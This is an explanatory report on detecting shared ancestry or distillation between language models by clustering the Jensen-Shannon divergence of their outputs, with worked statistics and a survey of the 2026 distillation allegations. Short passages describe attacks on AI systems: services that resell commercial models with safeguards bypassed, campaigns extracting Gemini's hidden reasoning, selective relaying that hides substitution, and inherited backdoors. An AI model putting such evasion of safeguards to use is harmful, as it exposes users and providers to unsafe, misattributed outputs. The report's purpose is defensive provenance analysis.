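# Clustering language models by the Jensen-Shannon divergence of their outputs to detect shared ancestry or distillation

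## What does it mean for two language models to be related?

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text and writes by drawing from those probabilities. Developers often build a new model from an existing one, and many train on text that another model wrote. Hugging Face, a public repository, hosts millions of models, and Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) observe in *LLM DNA* that the links between models often go undocumented. Clustering by Jensen-Shannon divergence can be used to infer those links by comparing what the models write. The result looks like a family tree, but it shows how similar the models' outputs are, and outputs can be similar without common descent.

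### How a model produces text

Models read and write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, a model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. This is the next-token distribution. After "The capital of France is", for instance, a model might put 0.95 on "Paris" and spread the rest thinly over thousands of other tokens. The software then picks a token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is therefore a product of the steps:

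p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Wu and colleagues formalize the same idea by defining a language model as a function that takes a piece of text and returns a score for every possible output sequence. Two models with quite different internals then count as the same model if they always return the same scores.

The prompt is the text to which a model responds. It may include a system prompt, a standing instruction that a developer places before the user's words to set such things as the assistant's name, tone and forbidden subjects. Users normally do not see the system prompt. Temperature, T, is a setting by which the software divides each token's score before converting the scores into probabilities. For example, if there are only two possible tokens and their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2 at T = 1, they become 0.94 and 0.06 at T = 0.5, and 0.67 and 0.33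 at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the probability of the likelier token approaches 1. One model can therefore produce quite different text under two system prompts or two temperatures, so this report uses "output distribution" to mean the probabilities a model gives to its possible outputs for a stated prompt and stated sampling settings.

A model's behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that training adjusts. Developers first train a model on a very large body of text to produce a base model. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a new, usually much smaller dataset. For example, a developer might fine-tune a base model on sample conversations to turn it into a chat assistant. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at any stage of training.

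Distillation is training a student model on the outputs of a teacher model. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the common procedure, in which the developer collects prompts, records the teacher's answer to each, and fine-tunes the student on the pairs. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method" that leading laboratories use to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models.

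The companies behind Claude, GPT and Gemini keep the models' weights private and sell access through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send a prompt and receive an answer. Someone who can query a model and see its outputs, but not its weights, has black-box access. In *Watermark Basins*, Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026) work with a strict form of black-box access, in which the investigator chooses the prompts and sees only sampled text.

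### Five relations that make outputs alike

Here, two models share ancestry if their weights derive from the same earlier model. Several relations between models produce similar outputs, but only some involve shared ancestry.

| Relation | What passed between the two models | Shared ancestry? |
|---|---|---|
| The same checkpoint under another name | All the weights, unchanged, or nothing if one service relays requests to the other | Yes |
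| One model fine-tuned from the other | The weights, which further training then changed | Yes |
| Two models fine-tuned from one base | Nothing directly; both began with the base model's weights | Yes |
| Teacher and student | Outputs | Not through distillation itself |
| Independent training on the same data | Nothing; the developers used the same texts | No |

Renaming happens at commercial scale. A company can copy a public checkpoint and give it a new name, or it can pass its customers' requests to somebody else's model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accuses Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, of forwarding almost 300,000 customer requests to Anthropic over ten days and displaying Claude's answers as Kimi's. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes criminal services such as Xanthorox, whose sellers advertise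 an independent model but use commercial APIs with the safeguards bypassed. In these cases no weights leave their owner, but to the customer the endpoint (the address that answers the requests) behaves like the hidden model.

Relaying can also be selective. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, forwarded requests to Claude only for some customers, whom it chose by text strings that identified their coding software. An endpoint run that way has no single output distribution, so a tester who queried it through an ordinary chat window could miss the substitution.

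Fine-tuning a base model makes it the parent of the new model, and two models fine-tuned from the same base are siblings. Distillation also relates a student to the teacher whose outputs it was trained on, and this can easily group models differently. Rawat and colleagues trained copies of four small models on the outputs of three teachers, using two sets of prompts, which made 24 students. The six students that began as Qwen2.5-3B are siblings, even though they did not all have the same teacher. A student that began as Qwen and one that began as Google's Gemma can have the same teacher but share no starting weights. A tree that groups models by teacher would therefore place these students differently from one that groups them by base, although both trees would show real relationships.

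A single model can also belong to two families. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B is a child of Qwen, because it started from the weights of one of Alibaba's Qwen models, and a student of DeepSeek-R1, because it was then trained on R1's outputs. Chang and colleagues later used it as the teacher for 1,200 other students. In an ordinary tree each model has one position, so a model like this cannot be placed near both of its sources unless the sources are close to each other.

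The line between distillation and independent training is also blurred. A developer may acquire a teacher's outputs without querying the teacher. Anthropic describes a market in which resellers of access to American models save their customers' conversations and sell the transcripts for training. The public web also now contains a good deal of chatbot writing, so two laboratories that download the same pages may both unintentionally train on a third company's outputs. Rawat and colleagues suspected that most leading models may already have been distilled from one another. For their controlled tests they mostly paired models from different American companies, reasoning that legal constraints limit distillation between those firms. Even then, they could not rule out earlier distillation for the Qwen models they included. This complicates any test of relatedness, which needs unrelated models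 to show how similar such models normally are.

### Who needs to know which relation holds

Developers who publish a model's weights usually attach a licence, which may restrict commercial use or require credit. The licence becomes difficult to enforce once other people fine-tune and rename the model. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) gives this as one reason to test where a model came from. Its approach relies on the observation that derived models keep much of their parent's pattern of outputs. To establish a breach, the owner has to show that the other model started from the licensed weights, and a resemblance that came from common training data would not be enough.

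Relatedness also matters for security, because models can inherit flaws from their base model, including backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger. Wu and colleagues list tracking backdoors between models as one use of a model family tree. A defect in one fine-tuned model is a reason to inspect both its base model and the other models fine-tuned from that base. Anthropic reports from its own research that a distilled student can gain dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the teacher's answers contained little on those subjects, but does not inherit the teacher's safeguards. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion and gives no figures, but if it is right, an auditor should not assume that a student is as safe as its teacher.

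Buyers have the simpler question of whether the endpoint is serving the model they paid for. Price, quality and confidentiality all depend on the answer. In one of the relayed sessions that Anthropic describes, an engineer building an internal system for a Chinese state-owned enterprise gave live login credentials from several large companies to what appeared to be Kimi. The credentials went to Claude, and the engineer had no way of knowing. A buyer in this position needs to establish that the served model is the advertised one. This is a stronger claim than that the two are related, but in principle it is easier to test, because the buyer can often query the advertised model directly and compare its outputs with the endpoint's.

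The best-known demand comes from providers who allege that a competitor distilled their models without permission.

### The distillation allegations of 2026

On 12 February 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini write out its full reasoning, which Google normally shows to users only in summary. It did not say who was behind the campaign, but attributed such attempts in general to researchers and private companies around the world. Eleven days later Anthropic said that three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges and DeepSeek for only about 150,000.

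The numbers grew over the year. In September Anthropic attributed distillation campaigns to seven laboratories based in China. It counted over 151 million exchanges from Alibaba and over 23 million from Moonshot between May and July, and 12.1 million from DeepSeek in 14 days of July. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese firms of targeting American models in a joint advisory, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). On 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation to improve Moonshot's own models, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026). Downing (2026) reported 16,000 extraction requests across 4,000 accounts in *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*.

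China's Ministry of Commerce replied to the advisory on 9 September that the charges lacked factual and legal grounds and that distillation is a neutral and widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. The ministry was also asked about Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July. It rejected the idea that Chinese companies had distilled from American models, but said the practice is widespread in both countries. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published that answer as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

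The evidence the providers describe comes largely from their own request records. Anthropic traced the February campaigns through IP addresses, request metadata and signs of common infrastructure, in some cases with corroboration from other companies. For Moonshot, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, the timing fitted the company's published product plans, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. The "behavioral fingerprinting" that Anthropic mentions refers to the behaviour of the customers sending the requests. Google likewise advises other providers to monitor API access. Rawat and colleagues, who include a researcher at OpenAI, say that existing detection across the industry relies mainly on requests and infrastructure, and not on how the suspected student model behaves. Watermarks, statistical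 patterns that a provider plants in its model's text, are a partial exception. Chang and colleagues note that Anthropic has applied them to Claude models released since August 2026.

Request records are good evidence that somebody collected a model's outputs and of how much they collected, but weaker evidence of what the collector trained afterwards. Anthropic states that Alibaba used the transcripts to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, yet its account of that campaign does not compare Qwen's outputs with Claude's. Outsiders also cannot inspect the records. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, pointed out that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link to Moonshot.

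Whether a model was distilled from another can remain in doubt even after the suspected student is public, as with Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, alleged that Moonshot had distilled it from Anthropic's model, but CyberScoop reported that he gave no details of how the government knew. At about the same time, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, declined to make a similar charge, though he had every commercial reason to. He said in an interview, covered in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*, that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs.

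### The proposal

An outsider who cannot see the records or the weights can still query the models. The proposed method puts a fixed set of prompts, called probes, to every model and estimates each model's output distribution from its answers. It then computes the Jensen-Shannon divergence for every pair of models, which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 bit for distributions with no overlap. A clustering procedure joins the two closest models, then the next closest models or groups, until a single tree contains them all. Models that join at a small distance are candidates for a family. The approach scales to large collections. Wu and colleagues built a tree of 305 models from 153 organisations, which involves 46,360 pairs, though they used a different measure of distance. Ancestry can only be inferred from a close pair, because each of the five relations can bring two models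 close together and the divergence does not identify which of them did.

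## What does the Jensen-Shannon divergence measure?

Suppose that four models, A, B, C and D, receive the prompt "Pick a number from 1 to 10", and that an investigator sorts the answers into "7", "3" and something else. The models have these output distributions, invented for illustration:

| Model | "7" | "3" | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
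| D | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

A and B both answer "7" most often, while C and D usually answer something else. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) expresses the difference between two models' answers as a single number. Its definition uses two older quantities, entropy and Kullback-Leibler divergence.

### Entropy and Kullback-Leibler divergence

Entropy measures how unpredictable a distribution is. An answer with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so an answer with probability 1/2 carries one bit and an answer with probability 1/8 carries three. The entropy of a distribution P is its average surprise, where the sum runs over all possible answers y:

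H(P) = Σ p(y) log₂(1/p(y))

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a model that always gives the same answer has an entropy of 0. For A the sum is 0.7 × 0.515 + 0.2 × 2.322 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 1.157 bits. B spreads its probability a little more evenly, so its entropy is higher, at 1.295 bits. C has the same entropy as A, because entropy depends only on the probabilities, not on which answers they belong to. Two models can therefore have the same entropy even if one favours "7" and the other avoids it.

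The Kullback-Leibler divergence compares two distributions answer by answer:

D(P‖Q) = Σ p(y) log₂(p(y)/q(y))

In data compression, an efficient code gives short labels to common answers and long labels to rare ones. The Kullback-Leibler divergence D(P‖Q) is the average number of extra bits per answer needed to record P's answers with a code designed for Q instead of one designed for P.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence is awkward for comparing a collection of models because it depends on the direction of the comparison. For example, D(A‖B) is 0.039 bits, but D(B‖A) is 0.042. D(P‖Q) is also infinite whenever P gives some probability to an answer that Q never gives. Such zeros are common because some services discard unlikely tokens before sampling, and a limited sample of answers will miss rare ones.

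### Comparing each model with the midpoint

Lin (1991), in *Divergence Measures Based on the Shannon Entropy*, avoided both problems by comparing P and Q with their midpoint, M = (P + Q)/2, instead of with each other. M is the output distribution of a service that flips a fair coin for every request and relays it to one model or the other. The JSD is the average divergence to this midpoint:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M)

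Swapping P and Q leaves the formula unchanged, so the JSD is symmetric. It is also always finite, and never more than 1 bit. M gives every answer at least half the probability that P gives it, so the ratio p/m is at most 2 and its base-2 logarithm is at most 1. D(P‖M) is therefore at most 1 bit. The same is true of D(Q‖M), and the JSD is the average of the two.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is symmetric, so it cannot show which of two models came first. The Kullback-Leibler divergence cannot show this either, even though swapping the two distributions can change its value. That change depends on the shapes of the distributions, not on the order in which developers trained the models.

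Writing out the logarithms and collecting the terms that contain m gives an equivalent formula:

JSD(P, Q) = H(M) − ½ (H(P) + H(Q))

A mixture of two different distributions is less predictable than the two distributions are on average, and the JSD measures the difference. Briët and Harremoës (2008) explain this in terms of compression in *Properties of Classical and Quantum Jensen-Shannon Divergence*. Someone who records answers from two models without knowing which model wrote each one must use a single code for both. The best single code is designed for the mixture M, and the JSD is the average extra code length per answer compared with knowing the source. Briët and Harremoës trace a general form of the measure to Gallager in 1968 and credit Sibson with showing its use in cluster analysis.

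Published values are comparable only if they follow the same convention. The maximum is 1 with base-2 logarithms and 0.693 with natural logarithms. *A New Class of Metric Divergences on Probability Spaces* (Österreicher and Vajda, 2003) uses natural logarithms and also omits the factor of one half on each of the two terms, so its maximum is 1.386.

### The four models compared

For A and B the midpoint is (0.65, 0.25, 0.10). The answer "something else" contributes nothing, because both models give it the same probability. The other two answers contribute:

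D(A‖M) = 0.7 log₂(0.7/0.65) + 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.25) = 0.07484 − 0.06439 = 0.01045

D(B‖M) = 0.6 log₂(0.6/0.65) + 0.3 log₂(0.3/0.25) = −0.06929 + 0.07891 = 0.00962

The average is 0.010 bits. Its square root, 0.100, is the Jensen-Shannon distance between A and B.

The entropy formula is quicker for A and C. Their midpoint is (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), which has an entropy of 1.522 bits. A and C each have an entropy of 1.157 bits, so the JSD is 1.522 − 1.157 = 0.365 bits and the distance is 0.604. The same steps give the other pairs:

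| Pair | JSD (bits) | Jensen-Shannon distance |
|---|---|---|
| A–B | 0.010 | 0.100 |
| C–D | 0.010 | 0.100 |
| B–D | 0.286 | 0.535 |
| A–D | 0.333 | 0.577 |
| B–C | 0.333 | 0.577 |
| A–C | 0.365 | 0.604 |

A clustering procedure would pair A with B and C with D long before it joined the two pairs.

The closeness of C and D depends on how the investigator sorted the answers. Suppose that C's "something else" answers are always "4" and D's are always "9". If "4" and "9" get separate categories, the JSD between C and D rises from 0.010 to 0.657 bits, which makes them less alike than A and C appear in the table. Merging categories can lower the JSD but never raise it, by the data-processing inequality, so a JSD calculated from coarse categories is a lower bound on the JSD between the full distributions.

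### Why the distance is a square root

Everyday distances obey the triangle inequality, which means that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. The JSD violates this rule in the table above, where the divergence from A to C is 0.365 bits, but the divergences from A to B and from B to C add up to only 0.343. The square roots of these divergences satisfy the inequality, since 0.100 + 0.577 = 0.677, which is more than 0.604.

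Endres and Schindelin (2003), in *A new metric for probability distributions*, proved that the square root of the JSD satisfies the triangle inequality, and Österreicher and Vajda published an independent proof the same year. Okamura (2023), in *Metrization of powers of the Jensen-Shannon divergence*, proved that no larger power does. He considered distributions that differ only slightly. Doubling a small difference between them roughly quadruples the JSD, so two equal steps add up to only about half the JSD of a single step covering the same difference, which violates the triangle inequality. The square root reduces the factor of four to two, so the two steps add up to about the same distance as the single step. With any higher power, the factor is still larger than two, and the two steps add up to less than the single step.

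The triangle inequality means that two models within 0.1 of the same base model must be within 0.2 of each other. With the raw divergence, the bounds can't simply be added this way. Briët and Harremoës proved a stronger result, that distributions can be represented as points in a geometric space, possibly with infinitely many dimensions, so that the straight-line distances between the points equal the Jensen-Shannon distances. Three dimensions are enough for four models.

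Taking the square root doesn't change which pairs are closest, but it changes the proportions. The divergence between A and C is about 36 times the divergence between A and B, but the distance is only about six times as large. Any later step that averages these values can therefore give different results for divergences than for distances.

### What one answer reveals about its source

Suppose someone flips a fair coin to choose between models A and C, sends the prompt once to the chosen model, and shows the answer to an observer who knows both models' output distributions. Before seeing the answer, the observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about which model produced it.

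If the answer is "7", the probability that it came from A is 0.7/(0.7 + 0.1) = 0.875, and 0.544 bits of uncertainty remain. An answer in the "something else" category favours C equally strongly. The answer "3" leaves the full bit of uncertainty, because both models give it with probability 0.2. The three outcomes have probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, so the average uncertainty left is 0.4 × 0.544 + 0.4 × 0.544 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.635 bits. One answer therefore removes 1 − 0.635 = 0.365 bits on average, which is the JSD between A and C.

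The same equality holds for every pair of distributions. *On the Upper Limit of Separability* (2017) uses it to measure how well the data from a single event can separate a signal from background. In information theory, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is the mutual information between the answer and its source, or how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Its maximum is 1 bit because an answer cannot remove more uncertainty than the coin flip created. One answer from A or B removes only 0.010 bits, about one hundredth of what the observer needs to be certain.

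The observer could also guess which model gave the answer, and the best strategy is to name the one more likely to give it. For A and C, this means guessing A after "7", C after "something else", and either after "3". This strategy is right 80% of the time. For A and B, the best strategy is right only 55% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip.

The measure that fixes this accuracy exactly is total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. *Generalized Bhattacharyya and Chernoff upper bounds on Bayes error using quasi-arithmetic means* (2014) states the identity for two equally likely sources:

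best accuracy = ½ (1 + total variation)

The JSD confines the accuracy to a range. If a is the best accuracy and h(a) is the entropy of a two-way choice with probabilities a and 1 − a, the bounds that Briët and Harremoës prove become:

1 − h(a) ≤ JSD ≤ 2a − 1

For two models that differ substantially, with a JSD of 0.365 bits, the best accuracy is between 68% and 84%. For two nearly identical models, with a JSD of 0.010 bits, the range narrows to between 50.5% and 56%.

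More answers improve the guess. According to *Sample complexity bounds for the Jensen-Shannon divergence* (2026), the number of answers the best classifier needs to reach a given error rate is inversely proportional to the JSD. The inequalities behind this result imply that after N independent answers the error is at most ½ × 2^(−N × JSD), with the JSD in bits. Ten answers are therefore enough to separate A from C with 95% accuracy, and about 330 to separate A from B. These figures assume that the observer knows both distributions exactly. Estimating them from samples adds another source of error.

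With enough answers, a test can thus distinguish any two models that are not identical, including a parent and its child. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025) fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3 8B on 1,000 examples and applied a statistical test to outputs from the original and the new version. After a single pass through the examples, the test detected the change more than half the time, even when the examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. Statistical proof that two models differ is therefore no evidence that they are unrelated. Building a family tree requires comparing the size of their divergence with the divergences between other models.

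### Other measures of difference

Alternatives to the JSD include total variation, the Bhattacharyya overlap and maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The Bhattacharyya overlap multiplies the two models' probabilities for each answer, takes the square root and sums the results. It is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with no answers in common. MMD compares pairs of answers using a kernel, a formula that scores how similar two answers are. The table uses the simplest kernel, which scores 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else.

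| Measure | A–B | A–C | A–D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen-Shannon distance | 0.100 | 0.604 | 0.577 |
| Total variation | 0.100 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Bhattacharyya overlap (higher means more alike) | 0.993 | 0.729 | 0.754 |
| MMD with exact matching | 0.020 | 0.720 | 0.620 |

Unlike the JSD, total variation gives the exact accuracy of a single guess. But total variation measures only how much probability has moved, not where it went, so by this measure C and D are equally far from A. The difference matters most for rare answers. Suppose a model splits its answers evenly between "7" and "3". A second model shifts 0.1 of its probability from "3" to "7", and a third shifts 0.1 from "3" to "9", an answer the first model never gives. The total variation from the first model is 0.1 in both cases. The JSD is only 0.007 bits for the second model but 0.054 bits for the third, because a "9" could not have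 come from the first model. This sensitivity helps find unusual phrases that may identify a model family, but it also gives weight to the answers that are hardest to estimate from a small sample.

The Bhattacharyya overlaps of independent answers multiply, which makes it easy to see how evidence accumulates. A and C have an overlap of 0.729 for one answer and 0.729¹⁰, or about 0.04, for a sequence of ten. The JSD has no equally simple rule, since it levels off as it approaches 1 bit. The measures are still closely related. Österreicher and Vajda describe a single family of divergences that contains the JSD, total variation and the squared Hellinger distance, which is a simple function of the overlap. All of these measures compare the probabilities that two models give to the same answer, and none depends on how similar different answers are to each other.

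MMD can account for how similar two different answers are. It adds the average similarity between two answers from P to the average similarity between two answers from Q, then subtracts twice the average similarity between an answer from P and an answer from Q. If three models always reply "7", "seven" and "blue" respectively, the JSD between any two of them is 1 bit, because they never give the same string. With a kernel that assigns a similarity of 1 to identical answers, 0.9 to "7" and "seven", and 0 to "blue" and either of the others, the MMD between the first two models is 1 + 1 − 1.8 = 0.2, and the MMD between either of them and the third is 2.

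Partial similarity is especially helpful with long answers, which seldom repeat word for word. A small sample of them may contain no two identical answers, so exact matching has nothing to count. Gao and colleagues used a kernel that counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. They tested whether it could detect watermarks and quantization, which means storing a model's weights at lower numerical precision. With an average of ten samples per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4%, higher than a test that used exact matching.

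The kernel compares wording, not meaning, and it can miss differences that the JSD would detect. If one model answers "red car" or "blue bus" with equal probability, and another answers "red bus" or "blue car" with equal probability, each word appears at each position equally often in both models' answers. The MMD is therefore 0, although the models have no answers in common and their JSD is 1 bit.

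A kernel that compared answers by meaning would also discard some useful evidence about ancestry. Models from unrelated developers often give answers with the same content, especially to factual questions, and such a kernel would rate those models as similar. A consistent preference for "seven" over "7" may be weak evidence of what a model can do, but it could have come from a parent or a teacher, and the JSD counts it in full.

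## How does hierarchical clustering group distributions by their shape?

Hierarchical clustering turns a table of distances into a tree, called a dendrogram. It needs no other data, so once an investigator has the Jensen-Shannon distance for every pair of models, the prompts and answers play no further part. The usual version builds the tree from the bottom up:

1. Put each model in a group of its own.
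2. Find the two groups with the smallest distance between them.
3. Merge them and record that distance as the height of the join.
4. Work out the distance from the new group to every other group.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until a single group contains every model.

Step 4 requires a rule, called the linkage, for measuring the distance between groups, because the original table gives only distances between single models. The documentation of SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, defines the three most common rules. Single linkage uses the smallest distance between a member of one group and a member of the other. Complete linkage uses the largest, and average linkage uses the mean of all these distances.

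### The four models as a tree

In the earlier example of four invented models, the closest pairs are A–B and C–D, each at a Jensen-Shannon distance of 0.100. The algorithm merges A with B and C with D at that height. Two groups remain, and the linkage determines the height at which they join:

| Linkage | Distance between {A, B} and {C, D} | Height of the last join |
|---|---|---|
| Single | Smallest of the four distances (B–D) | 0.535 |
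| Average | (0.604 + 0.577 + 0.577 + 0.535) / 4 | 0.573 |
| Complete | Largest of the four distances (A–C) | 0.604 |

The three trees have the same shape because the pairs are compact and far apart. The choice of linkage matters more when models form a chain. Suppose a developer releases seven versions of a model, each 0.1 from the one before, and the first and last are 0.5 apart. Single linkage puts all seven in one group at a height of 0.1, while complete linkage does so only at 0.5. Single linkage therefore suits a lineage that has drifted gradually, but it can also join two separate families through one intermediate model. For example, a model that started from Qwen's weights and learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs could join the Qwen and DeepSeek families.

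Ties can also affect the tree. If model X is 0.2 from both Y and Z, and Y and Z are 0.3 apart, the algorithm may pair X with either. SciPy and MATLAB may break such a tie differently, according to SciPy's documentation. The tie between A–B and C–D does not affect the tree because the two pairs share no model.

Single and complete linkage depend only on the order of the distances, so they produce the same groupings from the raw JSD as from its square root, but average linkage may produce different ones.

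### Cutting the tree and checking its fit

The investigator gets separate families by cutting the tree at a chosen height and keeping only the joins below it. For the four models, a cut at 0.3 gives the families {A, B} and {C, D}. A cut at 0.05 leaves four single models, and a cut at 0.7 leaves one group. A cut at 0.55 leaves one group under single linkage, which has already joined the two pairs, but two families under average or complete linkage.

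Under complete linkage, no two members of a group are further apart than the cut height. Single linkage guarantees only that each member of a group of two or more is within the cut height of some other member. Neither rule determines where to cut. Investigators often look for a large gap between the heights of successive joins, such as the gap between 0.100 and 0.535 here, but many collections of models have no such gap.

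A tree also simplifies the distances. The four distances between the two pairs range from 0.535 to 0.604, but an average-linkage tree represents them all as 0.573. The height at which a tree first joins two models is their cophenetic distance. The cophenetic correlation is the Pearson correlation, over all pairs, between these heights and the original distances. A value of 1 means that the heights increase linearly with the distances. For the four models, it is 0.996 under all three linkages. Investigators can also compare two trees of the same items by correlating their cophenetic distances.

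### A tree for any data

The algorithm returns a tree for any set of distances, even if the models are unrelated. With n models it always makes n − 1 merges, because it has no test for whether two groups are close enough to belong together.

Suppose four unrelated developers train models W, X, Y and Z, whose outputs have very little in common. W and X are 0.90 apart, Y and Z are 0.91 apart, and the other four distances are all 0.95. The algorithm pairs W with X and Y with Z, then joins the pairs. The resulting tree has the same shape as the one for A, B, C and D. The two trees differ only in their heights, and that difference is easy to overlook on a chart whose axis starts at 0.85.

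The cophenetic correlation measures how accurately a tree represents a table of distances. It can't show whether models are related, because the distances between unrelated models can also fit a tree perfectly. For W, X, Y and Z, the tree reproduces all six distances without error, so the correlation is exactly 1, which is higher than for the four models with two close pairs.

### Models that changed by different amounts

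Fine-tuning moves models different distances from their common ancestor, since one developer may adjust a base model lightly while another retrains it heavily. A linkage tree read as a family tree hides this difference, because it places every model at the same level at the bottom of the diagram, as if all of them had moved equally far.

Consider four more invented models. E and F come from one base model, and G and H from another. The developers of F and H changed them far more than the developers of E and G did:

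| Pair | Distance |
|---|---|
| E–G | 0.20 |
| E–F | 0.45 |
| G–H | 0.45 |
| E–H | 0.55 |
| F–G | 0.55 |
| F–H | 0.90 |

All three linkages merge E and G first because they are the closest pair, even though they come from different families. E and G are close only because neither has moved far from its base.

Neighbour joining, a method from evolutionary biology, allows branches of unequal length. Instead of merging the closest pair, it looks for models that are close to each other relative to their distance from everything else. Mihaescu, Levy and Pachter, in *Why neighbor-joining works*, give the selection formula for n items, where d(i, j) is the distance between i and j, and R(i) is the sum of the distances from i to all the others:

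Q(i, j) = d(i, j) − (R(i) + R(j)) / (n − 2)

The method joins the pair with the lowest Q and replaces it with a single node. The distance from that node to any other item is the average of the two joined items' distances to that item. The method repeats these steps until three items remain.

For the models above, R is 1.20 for E and G and 1.90 for F and H. Q is therefore 0.45 − 3.10/2 = −1.10 for both E–F and G–H, and −1.00 for the other four pairs, including E–G. Neighbour joining thus finds the true siblings. It also recovers the branch lengths used to build the table's distances, which are 0.05 for E and G, 0.40 for F and H, and 0.10 for the branch between the families.

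Neighbour joining groups A, B, C and D into the same pairs as the linkage methods. The branches to A and C are each 0.068 long, those to B and D are each 0.033, and the middle branch is 0.473. The branch lengths between any two models add up to within about 0.005 of their original distance. The longer branches mean only that the outputs of A and C are further from those of the opposite pair, not that A and C had more training. The tree has no root, so it does not show which model came first.

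Neighbour joining always finds the correct tree when the distances are additive, meaning each equals the sum of the branches between the two items. Mihaescu and colleagues cite Atteson's result that the method still finds the correct tree when the distances have errors of up to half the length of the shortest branch. They also show that it often succeeds with larger errors. With up to seven items, it finds the correct tree if the distances within every set of four give the right pairing for that set. With eight items, this condition is not always enough, and they give an example in which the method joins two items that are not neighbours in the true tree.

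Jensen-Shannon distances are not additive in general, and Briët and Harremoës's geometric representation suggests why. If two developers change the same base model in unrelated directions, the changes form a right angle, so their squared lengths add by Pythagoras's theorem. Two siblings that are each 0.2 from the base are then 0.283 apart, rather than the 0.4 that additive distances would give. Under this assumption, the raw JSD would be the better input for neighbour joining because it is the squared distance.

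### Currency returns as distributions

Chakraborty, Easwaran and Sinha (2020) applied this kind of clustering to exchange rates in *Uncovering the hierarchical structure of the international FOREX market*. They compared 75 currencies by the distributions of their daily returns between 1995 and 2016. The daily return is the logarithm of the ratio of one day's exchange rate to the previous day's, so a 1% rise gives a return of about 0.01.

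Some currencies are much more volatile than others. To remove that difference, the researchers normalised each currency's returns by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, then sorted them into bins 0.05 wide. The resulting histogram shows the shape of the distribution, such as whether the currency mostly makes moderate moves or alternates between long calm periods and sudden jumps. It does not show the currency's absolute volatility or when the moves happened.

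The histograms of currency returns correspond to the output distributions of language models, with each bin of returns corresponding to an answer. Chakraborty and colleagues computed the Jensen-Shannon distance between the histograms for each of the 2,775 pairs of currencies, then clustered the currencies with complete linkage. Cutting the tree at a distance of 0.47 gave 22 clusters, averaging three to four currencies each.

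Chakraborty and colleagues found that the clusters were consistent with the nature of the underlying economies. The method used no economic data apart from exchange rates, so this agreement is some evidence that the shape of a distribution carries information about its source. It is hard to say how much, because economies have no agreed family tree to score the result against, and a different cut would have produced a different number of clusters. Language models allow a better test, because the developers of many public models state which base model they used.

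### The reported heights

The heights plotted in the currency study must be something other than plain Jensen-Shannon distances. Complete linkage joins two groups at the largest distance between any two members of the merged group, so no join can be higher than the largest entry in the distance table. The Jensen-Shannon distance cannot exceed 1, or 0.833 with natural logarithms by the bound in *Lectures on Entropy. Part I* (2018). But the study includes a cut at 1.30, which would leave every currency in one group if the heights were plain Jensen-Shannon distances.

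A different scale may explain the height of 1.30. *Tight Bounds for Symmetric Divergence Measures* (2014) omits the factor of one half, as Österreicher and Vajda do, and the square root of that form can reach 1.41 with base-2 logarithms. The height would fit that scale, but not the formula that Chakraborty and colleagues print. If so, the groupings are unaffected and only the axis labels need correcting.

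A software error could also produce such heights. SciPy's clustering function needs distances as a list in which each pair appears once. If the input is a square table instead, the function treats each row as a set of coordinates and computes new distances between the rows. For A and C, the rows are (0, 0.100, 0.604, 0.577) and (0.604, 0.577, 0, 0.100), and the straight-line distance between them is 1.09 instead of 0.604. The four models would still form the same pairs, but the groupings could change in a larger collection, because the function would be comparing each item's distances to the whole collection. There is no direct evidence that this happened in the currency study.

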